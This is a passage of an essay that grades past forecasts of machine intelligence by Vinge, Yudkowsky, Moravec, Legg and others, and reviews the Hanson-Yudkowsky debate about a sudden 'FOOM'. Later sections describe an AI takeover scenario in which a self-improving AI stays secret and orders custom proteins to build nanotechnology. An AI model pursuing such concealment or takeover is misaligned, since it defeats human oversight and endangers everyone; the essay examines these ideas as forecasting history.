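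Yudkowsky gets a mixed score in the review. He had expected some new approach to invalidate the whole calculation, and Alexander thinks none has so far. The closest candidate was the models introduced around 2024 that improve their answers by computing for longer before they reply, but Alexander considers this change too small to count. Yudkowsky had also argued that AI would come before the 2050s either way, because if current methods would take that long, researchers would find better ones first. His shorter timeline now looks better than Cotra's, even though existing methods turned out to be fast enough.

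All these verdicts compare one forecast with other forecasts. Alexander credits the corrected model with a date, 2030, that "matches the current vibes", but many people who expect AI around then are extrapolating the same trends in computing and efficiency, so their agreement is weak confirmation. If human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do nearly all human work, arrives in 2050, Cotra's original date will have been better than the corrected one, even though her growth rate was wrong.

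## Forecasts with a date for machine intelligence

Moravec's and Bostrom's calculations gave firm dates mainly for hardware. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Legg gave a year for machine intelligence itself, as did Moravec in a later book about robots. To grade such a forecast, we need to know the event, the deadline and roughly how confident the forecaster was, and any of these can change within a single essay.

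The oldest example is from 1965, when I. J. Good wrote, in a passage Vinge later quoted, that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so Good was wrong, but he was not wildly overconfident, since he had claimed only better-than-even odds.

### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge presented his essay at a NASA symposium at the end of March 1993. The abstract begins: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He wrote that the human era would end shortly after that. In the main text, he predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would actually be created within thirty years. He noted the writer Charles Platt's remark that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years. To avoid the same vagueness, Vinge named the years: "I'll be surprised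 if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

These are two claims with different deadlines. The thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. That model wrote fluently and passed many written exams, but it was not generally more intelligent than people. Vinge's prediction in the main text, which was for superhuman intelligence itself, was therefore wrong. In the abstract he predicted only the "technological means", and that could still prove correct if, for example, somebody builds a superhuman machine in 2028 with chips and methods that existed in 2023.

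The claim about 2005 to 2030 is still open, and there is more reason to treat it as his forecast. He offered it as the more exact version, and he kept it in *Technological Singularity*, the version without the abstract that he published in the *Whole Earth Review* that winter. He repeated it in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk to AI researchers. There he wrote that he still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the fairly near future, and he gave the same dates.

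"Non-catastrophic" is a condition, so a world war that stopped computer research would excuse Vinge if his forecast failed. He had never claimed certainty either, and in a talk five years earlier he called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing" (Vinge, 2005).

Vinge's dates are clearer than the event he predicted. In 1993 he meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence by any of several means, including people working closely with computers. He also wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. On a loose reading, the event had already happened when he predicted it. Vinge clearly meant something stronger: a mind that would drive progress by itself and leave people unable to follow. By 2010 he was applying the dates to "the Singularity", which requires those consequences as well as the mind.

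His own premises also make 2030 look a little early. He reported a 1992 workshop at which most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. He thought the software would probably take many false starts, and that self-aware machines would therefore not arrive until hardware was substantially more powerful than a brain. If computers had matched the brain's power only in the second half of that range, there would have been little or no time left to develop the software by 2030.

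At the end of 2026, no machine surpasses humans in general intelligence, although the Riemann proof, if it holds up, is superhuman work in one field. Vinge's forecast has four more years to come true, until the end of 2030.

### The signs he expected first

Vinge also described signs that the Singularity was approaching, so his forecast can be partly checked now. He expected automation to take over increasingly high-level work until the old predictions of "true technological unemployment" came true. The first part describes 2026 well, as AI companies are automating programming and parts of their own research. Mass unemployment has not followed, though weak employment among young people in the jobs most exposed to AI could be an early sign of it.

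Another sign Vinge expected was that ideas would spread faster, with even the most radical soon becoming commonplace. He recalled that when he started writing, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 this seemed to take about eighteen months, though he joked that he might just be losing his imagination. His own idea is a counterexample, since it took some thirty years to get from a NASA symposium to the heads of the largest technology companies. He was right that talk of the Singularity would become common before the event, although companies' annual reports hardly mention it.

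He thought the event would probably surprise even the researchers responsible, and imagined one of them protesting that "we were just tweaking some parameters". So far, the laboratories have instead published estimates of how much of their own research AI does, and argued in public about whether the threshold has been crossed. This fits the "soft takeoff" he discussed as a possibility in 2005, which would last years and might leave people disagreeing about when it began and ended. He contrasted it with a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He gave reasons to think a hard takeoff was plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one.

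Unusually, Vinge also listed what people should see if he was wrong. In 1993 he said that, in that case, hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. This partly happened. The clock speeds of ordinary processors stopped climbing in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers put more processors on each chip and total computing power kept growing.

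In 2005 he suggested, half as a joke, another way to fail. The usefulness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same amount of usefulness, so exponential growth in chips would produce only linear progress in what they could do. He expected large software projects to fail in such a world, and demand for hardware to fall behind supply. The giant data centres of the 2020s are strong evidence that demand has not fallen behind. They are weaker evidence against the logarithmic relationship, since companies might pay enormous sums for modest improvements that were valuable enough.

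### Yudkowsky's doubling series

Yudkowsky wrote *Staring into the Singularity* in 1996, as a teenager. The essay opens with the calculation described earlier, in which computers take over the research that makes computers faster. Yudkowsky combined the computing speeds and doubling time of the day with an estimate of the brain's raw processing power, and found that "the numbers match in: 2021". He added that he would like to do it sooner. Papworth's blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reproduces the opening, including the date.

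So the hardware equals a brain in 2021. The explosion starts then and takes four years, which puts the Singularity in 2025.

This timetable rests on two separate assumptions, one about hardware and one about AI. The 2021 date assumes that human-equivalent AI would appear as soon as computers were fast enough, which was false. The hardware was nearly cheap enough for a home computer by 2022, but the machines of 2021 had nothing like a person's general ability.

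The explosion depends on the claim that every doubling takes the same two years of *work*, however many doublings have gone before. Suppose instead that each doubling takes *k* times as much work as the last. Because the researchers also think twice as fast each time, the calendar time for each step is *k*/2 times that of the step before, and the total is

2 ÷ (1 − *k*/2) years, if *k* is less than 2.

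With *k* = 1, as in Yudkowsky's case, the total is four years. With *k* = 1.5 it is eight years, and at *k* = 2 or more the sum diverges. Hanson's objection from the history of chip design is a reason to think *k* is above 1.

The series also assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. Faster chips need factories, and building those doesn't speed up just because the designers think faster. Suppose each doubling needs only three months of construction on top of the thinking. The thinking still adds up to no more than four years, but the construction time never shrinks. Ten years after human equivalence, speed would have doubled about 24 times, making machines some 17 million times as fast. That would be an extraordinary change, but the speed would never become infinite, so the series would not give a date for a singularity.

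Yudkowsky later moved away from both assumptions. In a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he wrote that the key question is the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking power a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. This is roughly what *k* stands for. On his website, he wrote that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", the trend of regular doublings in computer hardware. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues against Moravec that a graph of computer power cannot give a date for AI, and that argument applies equally to Yudkowsky's own date of 2021.

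### The Singularity Institute's own AI

At the start of 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, a plan for building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and improves itself until it is more intelligent. Yudkowsky (2000) set a target of 2010 and preferred 2005. He described the target as the probable deadline for finishing before other, more destructive technologies arrived, and said it was "not the most likely date". Because 2010 was a target rather than a forecast, this document alone does not justify scoring it as a failed prediction.

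Within about a year, Yudkowsky did make a forecast. He expected his institute's final-stage AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel quotes the forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

The reasons he gave at the time survive on the Extropians' mailing list. Another member, Jim Fehlinger, complained that the predicted date of the Singularity seemed to keep moving earlier. He remembered Yudkowsky's date as 2035, then 2025, and now 2008, which was before he would have paid off his mortgage. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, Yudkowsky (2001) advised him to keep paying, since the range still went up to 2020. But he said 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", so Fehlinger could rely on it happening before then.

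Yudkowsky's main reason was that he had stopped imagining a worldwide effort and had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He also argued that the brain needs so much parallel hardware only because its neurons are slow, firing about 200 times a second, and that a fast chip could do the same steps one after another with far less total computing. This cut his estimate of the computing power required by three or four orders of magnitude.

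In a message the next day, he mentioned the old estimate of 10¹⁷ operations a second, available in 2025. Dividing that by a thousand to ten thousand leaves 10¹³ to 10¹⁴, the same figures Moravec had reached from the retina. Computer power then needs 10 to 13 fewer doublings, at 18 months each, which brings the date forward 15 to 20 years, from 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. The hardware argument alone therefore produces almost exactly his new forecast, with no allowance for the software taking longer.

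Samantha Atkins, also on the list, asked Yudkowsky where he had written any of this up, what funding and staff he had, and "Where is the beef?" He answered that he had said only that he thought he knew how to do it. He then listed the steps ahead, the first of which was to obtain tax-exempt status.

The institute did not build a seed AI by 2010 or by 2020. Developments since 2020 do not make the forecast correct, because it named a particular team as well as a date. Yudkowsky gave his range without a probability, but he expressed great confidence when he told someone to rely on a Singularity before 2025. He later disowned his work from before 2003.

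### Moravec's four generations of robots

Moravec's *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999) has a more gradual timetable. He expected companies to sell four generations of "universal" robots, about ten years apart, each comparable to a more capable animal than the last.

| Date | Comparable animal | Computing power | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Lizard | A few thousand MIPS | Moving around and handling objects in ordinary places, for many different jobs |
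| 2020 | Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | Learning on the job from success and failure |
| 2030 | Monkey | A few million MIPS | Rehearsing a task in a mental model of the world |
| 2040 | Human | 100 million MIPS | Reasoning |

When Vinge cited this book in 2010, he said that the hardware side of Moravec's picture still seemed to be on track. He was right to limit the claim to hardware. Moravec's lizard-level robot was supposed to be a general worker that could clean the floor one hour and fetch and carry the next, but the best-known household robot of 2010 could only vacuum floors. No general-purpose household robot was available then, and such robots are still rare in homes in 2026, though companies show machines that fold laundry and carry boxes.

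The second generation of robots is also late. Robots now learn from experience, but mostly in advance, on their makers' computers. An owner cannot train one by approving or disapproving of what it does. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but LeCun's objection about self-driving cars applies to them too.

Slow hardware progress cannot explain the delay. The 2022 graphics card that nearly met Moravec's price forecast runs at about 83 million MIPS, which is well above his estimate for a monkey's brain and close to his estimate for a human's. It arrived eight years before the date he gave for monkey-level machines.

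Moravec was more wrong about the order of the stages than about their dates. He expected reasoning to come last, after the bodily skills that animals evolved first, but programs learned to write essays and prove theorems while robots still struggled to clear a table. His 2040 forecast therefore now needs to be judged separately for reasoning and for physical skill. A machine that reasons as well as a person may arrive more than a decade before 2040. For a robot that can do whatever a person can do in a kitchen or on a building site, fourteen years remain and the earlier stages are behind schedule.

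### Legg's probabilities

Of all these forecasters, only Legg attached numbers to his uncertainty. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he tried to be more precise, he still put the most likely year at about 2025, with a mean of 2028 and 90% confidence in a date between 2018 and 2036. He also predicted that when AGI arrived, sceptics would deny it.

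He later described the distribution as log-normal, a lopsided curve that rises quickly and has a long tail of late dates. With such a curve, the most likely value and the average are enough to determine everything else. Counting from 2010, they are 15 and 18 years away, and if σ² measures the spread,

18 ÷ 15 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ² is about 0.12,

median = 15 × e^(σ²) = about 17 years.

Legg's forecast therefore puts half the probability before the start of 2027. Whether or not AGI has arrived by then, the forecast will not yet have been badly wrong.

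The forecast's narrow range is more doubtful. Carl Shulman, who works on the long-term effects of AI, objected under the post that most people of comparable ability and knowledge would not give dates so close together. He said that anyone claiming 90% confidence needed to explain why the others disagreed, and named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind, as someone who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AI gave roughly similar estimates, but admitted that he had probably selected them. He also said he hoped Tenenbaum was right.

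Legg was less consistent than he thought. In a 2011 questionnaire, he put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. The 50% date is within a year or two of the one on the 2009 curve, but that curve reaches 90% in about 2036, fourteen years earlier. Yet at the end of 2011 he announced that he was leaving his prediction unchanged. A scorer has to choose one version, and the choice will matter a lot if AGI has not arrived by 2040.

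He also made some nearer-term predictions, which did fairly well. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, and this happened in 2022. In December 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI", a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, came close in 2022, about three years late.

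The questionnaire also asked for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. Legg suggested a machine that learns a very wide range of games from what it perceives and carries its understanding from one game to another. Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games at least partly match that description.

Legg's current forecast keeps the same date but applies it to a different event. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he now distinguishes minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which also covers exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

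A forecaster who learns nothing new should move the median later over time, because every year without AGI rules out some of the early dates. Someone who had held the 2009 curve and seen no AGI by the end of 2025 would have had to move the median to late 2030. Since Legg stayed at 2028, he must have seen faster progress than he expected or be forecasting an easier event, and probably both. "Roughly human level" in 2009 could have meant either of his present categories.

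### The verdicts

The table applies the three readings of arrival as of the end of 2026. "Missed" means the deadline passed without the event.

| Forecast | Event and deadline | Stated confidence | High scores on broad tests | Nearly all human work | Transformed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by 2000 | "More probable than not" | Missed | Missed | Missed |
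| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence by 2023 | "I believe" | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993, repeated 2010 | The same, between 2005 and 2030 | "Surprised" otherwise | Open; superhuman in parts of mathematics | Open | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | Human equivalence in 2021, and from his series a Singularity in 2025 | None | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, about 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses people by 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | None for the range; told a reader to rely on 2025 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
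| Moravec, 1999 | Robots with human ability by about 2040 | None | Open; arguably met for reasoning alone | Open | Open |
| Legg, 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI, most likely in 2025 | 90% for 2018 to 2036 | Arguably met in 2026 | Open | Open |

The choice of reading does not affect the forecasts that have expired, because the machines of 2000, 2020 and 2023 fell short of all three readings. It will decide whether the remaining forecasts count as correct. Someone who accepts test results could already count Legg as right. Someone who requires a visible change in the world economy may not see one until after 2030, and would then count Vinge as wrong even if the machine he had in mind exists by that date.

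### Misquoted forecasts

Online verdicts on these predictions are often harsher, and some rely on faulty quotations. Boys Who Cried AI, an archive of failed AI forecasts, had an entry for Legg with a predicted arrival of 2018 and the status "Closed". It quoted him as describing "a distribution that puts significant mass on the years around 2018" and cited the 2011 questionnaire. That quotation does not appear in the questionnaire, where Legg answered the question about dates with only the years 2018, 2028 and 2050.

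The scoring was worse than the quotation. Legg gave 2018 as the year by which he saw a 10% chance of human-level AI. The archive marked him wrong because no such AI existed by then, an outcome he had thought 90% likely. A later copy of the list has no entry for Legg.

Other entries have smaller faults. The archive ends Vinge's forecast at 2023 and omits the sentence about 2030. It lists Yudkowsky's doubling series as a prediction of the Singularity in 2021, but the series was only supposed to begin that year. It says Moravec predicted humanlike computers by 2010, as Yudkowsky's dialogue also does, but Moravec's own books indicate otherwise. Its entry on the seed AI quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the program to be "going critical", while Garfinkel quotes him as expecting it to "reach transhumanity". At least one of them misquotes him, but both give the same years, so the verdict doesn't change.

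## How the forecasters expected machine intelligence to be built

Forecasters based each of these dates on a route, the technical path by which they expected someone to build machine intelligence. The routes are easier to grade than most of the dates, because companies have now built machines that do well on broad tests, and the main steps they took are publicly known.

### How today's systems are built

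A language model starts as a large neural network, a web of simple calculating units whose connections have numerical weights, initially random. Its makers feed it trillions of words of human writing and have it guess each next word. A procedure called backpropagation then works backwards through the network and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right word more likely. To guess well across so much text, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

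Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that people preferred or that passed an automated check. Nobody writes the resulting abilities as code. The code that runs the model is fairly short, and almost everything the model can do depends on its billions of weights.

AI is being built on an industrial scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

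### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky expected a few exceptional programmers to write a seed AI, a program that understood its own design well enough to improve it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* describes the preparations. In 2001 the Singularity Institute announced a new programming language, Flare, for problems that "cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Yudkowsky also wrote a long design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and a paper on how a mind's parts fit together. By 2005 he was telling prospective recruits that the project would need less time and fewer people with a deeper theory of AI, but that those people would have to be brilliant.

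In a 2008 blog post, later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky explained why self-modification mattered. If a sufficiently advanced AI were asked for a chess program, it would write one, as a human programmer would, and be no smarter afterwards. If it were asked for a better way to store and retrieve memories, it could install the answer in itself and tackle the next problem with a better memory. He argued that people cannot do this, since even inventing the scientific method did not rewire anyone's brain.

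Yudkowsky was right that a machine able to do AI research would be unlike earlier inventions, and the largest AI companies now measure their progress towards one. He was wrong about almost everything else on this route. The institute's programming language and designs contributed nothing obvious to the systems that followed. Current models can't improve themselves much by editing their source code, because their abilities are in the weights, which neither they nor their makers can rewrite by hand. A better design usually requires another training run, which takes a lot of time and hardware.

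He also thought hardware mattered little. In 2008 he suspected that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from that year, or perhaps from 1996, though he called this "a very rough eyeball estimate". By Moravec's figures, a 1996 desktop ran somewhat under 100 million instructions a second. Even at 100 million, it would have needed about six billion years to do the computing used to train GPT-4. But he was describing a mind designed by someone who understood intelligence. Such a design may exist, so the comparison doesn't refute him, though nobody has found one and AI has advanced without it.

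### Networks that learn like a child

Bostrom's route was much closer to how machine intelligence was actually built. He proposed giving a large neural network cameras, microphones and robot limbs, and letting it learn as a child does, from the objects and adults around it. He saw little promise in Cyc, a project whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb.

He saw a risk that the brain might depend on a huge amount of genetically specified wiring, with a separate inherited design for every ability, each of which engineers would have to copy. He thought the evidence was against this. When researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use the visual part of the cortex to read Braille. The cortex therefore looked like a general-purpose learner,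 governed by perhaps two or three learning rules.

Much of this has held up. Companies now use the same basic network design for text, images and sound, and systems that learn have outperformed hand-coded ones almost everywhere. He was also right that one machine could copy another's skills, since companies run many copies of each trained model.

Bostrom expected backpropagation to be a dead end. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly beyond that, and that it needed a precise error signal for every output, which he could not see how to supply outside a few specialized tasks. Engineers solved the first problem largely with more computing power. They solved the second by training networks to predict the next word in ordinary text, where the correct answer is always available. Neuroscience contributed little to either solution. AlexNet, the network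 that set off the present boom, appeared in 2012, the year by which Bostrom hoped to have the rules by which the brain works. It was an image-recognition program trained by backpropagation on graphics cards.

He also thought a machine would get its experience through its senses, but today's models got most of theirs from what people had written.

### Scanned brains

Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) described a way to build machine intelligence without understanding how intelligence works. An engineer can move an old program to a new computer without understanding the program, by writing software that imitates the old machine. Hanson argued that the same could be done with a person, given a sufficiently detailed brain scan, a good model of how each type of brain cell responds to its inputs, and a fast enough computer. The result, which he calls an emulation or "em", would think like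 the person scanned, and its owner could copy it as often as the hardware allowed.

Brain emulation is appealing because engineers know how to measure all of its difficulties. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay that grades both men's predictions, Hanson still thought in 2008 that emulations were slightly more likely to come first than hand-coded AI. Yudkowsky expected AI first, and so far he has been right.

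Brain scanning has progressed very slowly. Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986 and the roughly 140,000 neurons of a fruit fly in 2024. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and a wiring map omits much of how each cell behaves. Bostrom had hopes for the Blue Brain project, which in 2005 aimed to simulate 10,000 neurons of cortex within three years. In 2015 the project published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons, which reproduced patterns of electrical activity but not thought. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* concludes that Hanson's scenario has become less likely because machine learning has advanced so much faster than uploading.

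Hanson's broader point has held up better. In 2011 he said that machines were so far behind people that they would have to inherit what was already in human heads. Training on human writing does this crudely, by copying what people produce rather than their brains.

### Robots, networks and human-machine teams

Moravec also wanted to follow nature, but by building abilities in the order they evolved. Animals evolved sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, and abstract reasoning came very late. He inferred that reasoning was a thin layer on top of much older skills and would not work properly without them. He therefore thought roboticists should start with perception and work upwards, and that their work would eventually join up with that of researchers who had started from logic.

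Moravec is also famous for an observation that suggests machine reasoning could come before capable robots. In *Mind Children* he noted that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Others named this "Moravec's paradox", and it describes AI in 2026 very well. He took it as evidence that reasoning programs lacked a foundation, but a program could learn to reason usefully without a body because people had already written so much about the world. He was right about the importance of hardware and about learning by reward, but wrong that robots had to come first.

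Vinge thought superhuman intelligence might come from a computer, from large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, from biological improvement of the brain, or from people working so closely with computers that the combination would count as superhuman. He gave special attention to the last route, which he thought might be easier because people could build on human minds without first understanding them. As a start, he suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments.

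Chess organizers tried pairing humans with computers from 1998. For some years, these teams beat the best programs playing alone, but the programs kept improving and human partners now add little or nothing. Mathematics may now be at the stage where teams still have the advantage. The Riemann proof, if it holds up, came from a mathematician working with a model, which fits Vinge's description better than anyone else's. If mathematics follows chess, such teams will be superhuman for a few years before the human becomes unnecessary. Nothing resembling an awakened internet has appeared.

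### Molecular nanotechnology

Several of these writers expected another technology to arrive before AI or at about the same time. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler argued that engineers would learn to build machines out of individual molecules. His evidence was that living cells already contain programmable molecular machines called ribosomes, which follow genetic instructions to join small molecules into proteins. He reasoned that engineers could design proteins that worked as simple tools, use those to build sturdier tools, and eventually make an "assembler" that could build almost any stable structure, including another assembler.

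The assemblers' ability to copy themselves made the idea both attractive and frightening. In Drexler's illustration, an assembler copies itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy does the same. Ten hours is enough time for 36 doublings, which turn one assembler into about 69 billion (2³⁶).

Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was close. In a 1999 passage that Garfinkel quotes, he pointed out that laboratories could already turn any chosen DNA sequence into a protein and position single atoms with a probe. He recalled a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate that reached atomic scale in about 2035, but he thought recent inventions had made it obsolete. Drexler's rough estimate was 2013, and Yudkowsky's own guess was "no later than 2010".

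He thought that a technology powerful enough to destroy the planet was virtually certain to be deliberately misused. He believed civilization would eventually have to either create superintelligence or wipe itself out, however many nanotechnological wars it survived first. He therefore wanted superintelligence to come first. According to Garfinkel, this was much of the reason for founding the institute and for its urgency.

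The date was wrong, since no general-purpose assembler exists at the end of 2026. Most of what companies sell as nanotechnology is fine particles, coatings and materials. Garfinkel summarizes the forecast as human extinction "by default", but the passage he quotes is slightly weaker because it allows for repeated wars and recovery. The warning depended on a machine nobody has built, so it remains untested. Yudkowsky had also set aside a trend line in favour of a few exciting inventions and brought his date forward by about 25 years. Two years later he did much the same with his date for AI.

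Whether assemblers are possible is still in dispute. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, objected in the early 2000s that mechanical fingers built of atoms would be too thick to work among other atoms, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his design needed no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes assemble molecules precisely without them. These examples show that some molecular factories are possible, since living cells contain them, but not that one could build almost anything or work in hard, dry materials as he proposed.

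Progress has been best in protein design, the part nearest to biology. The 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry went to David Baker, for designing new proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind, for using AI to predict proteins' shapes. AI has arrived before the assembler and is helping with the first step towards it. Hanson had raised the possibility of this order in 2008, writing that if "full nanotech" meant completely automated manufacturing, it was not at all obvious that anyone could achieve it without full AI.

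By then Yudkowsky, too, had reversed the sequence and expected an AI to invent nanotechnology, by ordering custom proteins from a laboratory over the internet. Hanson said that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes are fairly general factories and can copy themselves. Hanson said this only showed how much intelligence Yudkowsky was attributing to a week-old machine that had no other visible achievements.

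### The debate about a sudden leap

That exchange was part of a longer debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. They argued for weeks in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared, and debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Both expected machines to eventually do most of the world's thinking, but they disagreed about whether one project would get so far ahead of the others that it could take over.

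Yudkowsky expected a jump, which he called "FOOM", within weeks or hours to a machine that could achieve in a short time what would take humans decades. He usually pictured a small team finding a deep new insight, combining it with published work and building the machine in a basement. Later in the debate, he said his argument would hold equally well if the rise took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret that long. A fair scorer should therefore allow him two years rather than a week.

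His main argument was that an AI working on its own design would get better at improving itself with each improvement. Bonds illustrate the effect of this feedback. If a bond pays a fixed sum *m* each year and the owner spends it, total income after *t* years is *m* × *t*, a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with every payment, the growth rate depends on the amount already accumulated, and the total follows the exponential curve *e*^(*mt*). Evolution and science lacked this feedback, because evolution improved brains without becoming any smarter itself, and people improved science with much the same brains throughout.

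Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either "flatline or FOOM", meaning stall or improve explosively, because progress at a pace people could follow would require a very exact law of diminishing returns. A compiler, which translates code into a faster form, can be run on itself, but it gains speed once and then stops. Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, also stalled after a few improvements. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear reaction. If each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average, the reaction dies away, but at 1.0006 it grows, and after 10,000 rounds it is about 400 times as strong.

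That exactness matters less than he supposed, as a variation on his doubling series shows. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later one takes 1.8 times as much work as the last. Because the researchers double in speed each time, each step takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, and speed becomes infinite after 20 years. If each doubling instead takes 2.2 times as much work, each step takes a tenth longer than the one before, and speed keeps growing but never becomes infinite. Yet in the first nine and a half years, speed grows 64-fold in the first case and 16-fold in the second. People living through that decade would see fast but manageable progress either way, and would find it hard to tell which path they were on. Yudkowsky warned that such equations could not really describe a self-improving AI, and a sudden threshold would change this result, but the equations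 alone do not make gradual progress unlikely.

He argued from evolution that returns would stay high. A human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet humans have achieved vastly more than chimpanzees, so he saw no sign of diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Language models have behaved differently, since GPT-4 took more than 60 times as much computation to train as GPT-3. Hanson said in 2008 that he had not managed to understand the evolutionary argument.

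Hanson drew on the history of technology. In real economies, he said, dozens of factors speed one another up and others slow them down, and the total usually comes to steady exponential growth. A calculation with two factors leaves out the ones that slow growth. He also used Douglas Engelbart as a test case. Engelbart understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computers, and his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. The team was a clear example of a small group using its own tools to make better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never gained a dominant position. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

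He also said that a leader's advantage grows when success depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again, and shrinks when competitors copy each other, share standards and need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted these factors but added the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

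Hanson guessed that Yudkowsky's scenario implied economic output rising by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel attributes this figure to Yudkowsky, but Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that it didn't sound right, except perhaps for the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected some years of human work to reach the critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before nanotechnology. That is still an extraordinary forecast, since even the low end is a hundredfold gain.

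### Who was right so far

The table sets out the claims that events have tested, at least in part.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc's hand-entered knowledge a promising start? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky right |
| Which comes first, AI or emulated brains? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky ahead |
| Does progress need enormous computing power? | No | Largely, yes | Hanson right |
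| Will one project's improvements help others? | Hardly | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson right |
| Must machines absorb human knowledge? | Only a little | Yes, a vast amount | Mostly Hanson |
| How many insights are missing? | About ten | Thousands, mostly small | Depends how one counts |
| Will one project leap ahead of the world? | Yes | Very unlikely | Has not happened; still open |

Yudkowsky proposed a good test for AI systems such as Cyc, which was to replace every English word in the system's database with a random string and see what it could still do. He thought Cyc might still be able to count and check simple logic, but that its apparent knowledge of engineers or apples came from the reader's understanding of the words. Hanson admired Cyc because he thought AI programs failed mainly for lack of knowledge. He was right that they lacked knowledge, but wrong to think that people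 could supply it by typing it in.

Yudkowsky's clearest failure was that he could not imagine any two AI projects sharing what they had learned, since every project he had seen at conferences had its own design. He thought even two AIs of the same design would form concepts in what amounted to different languages. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then converge, as cars did after steam had competed with petrol. AI did converge on neural networks, and largely on a single type, the transformer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that people can even average the weights of two image generators trained from a common starting point and get a working mixture.

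The role of human knowledge is harder to judge. Yudkowsky claimed a victory in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human study of the board game Go by playing only against itself. Hanson replied that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. According to the essay, more complicated games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2 still required human examples. That is true of DeepMind's StarCraft player, but OpenAI's Dota player learned from scratch by playing against itself, with rewards that people had designed. The evidence from games therefore somewhat favours Yudkowsky, but the evidence from language models strongly favours Hanson, because they depend on a large fraction of everything people have written and are far more general than any game player.

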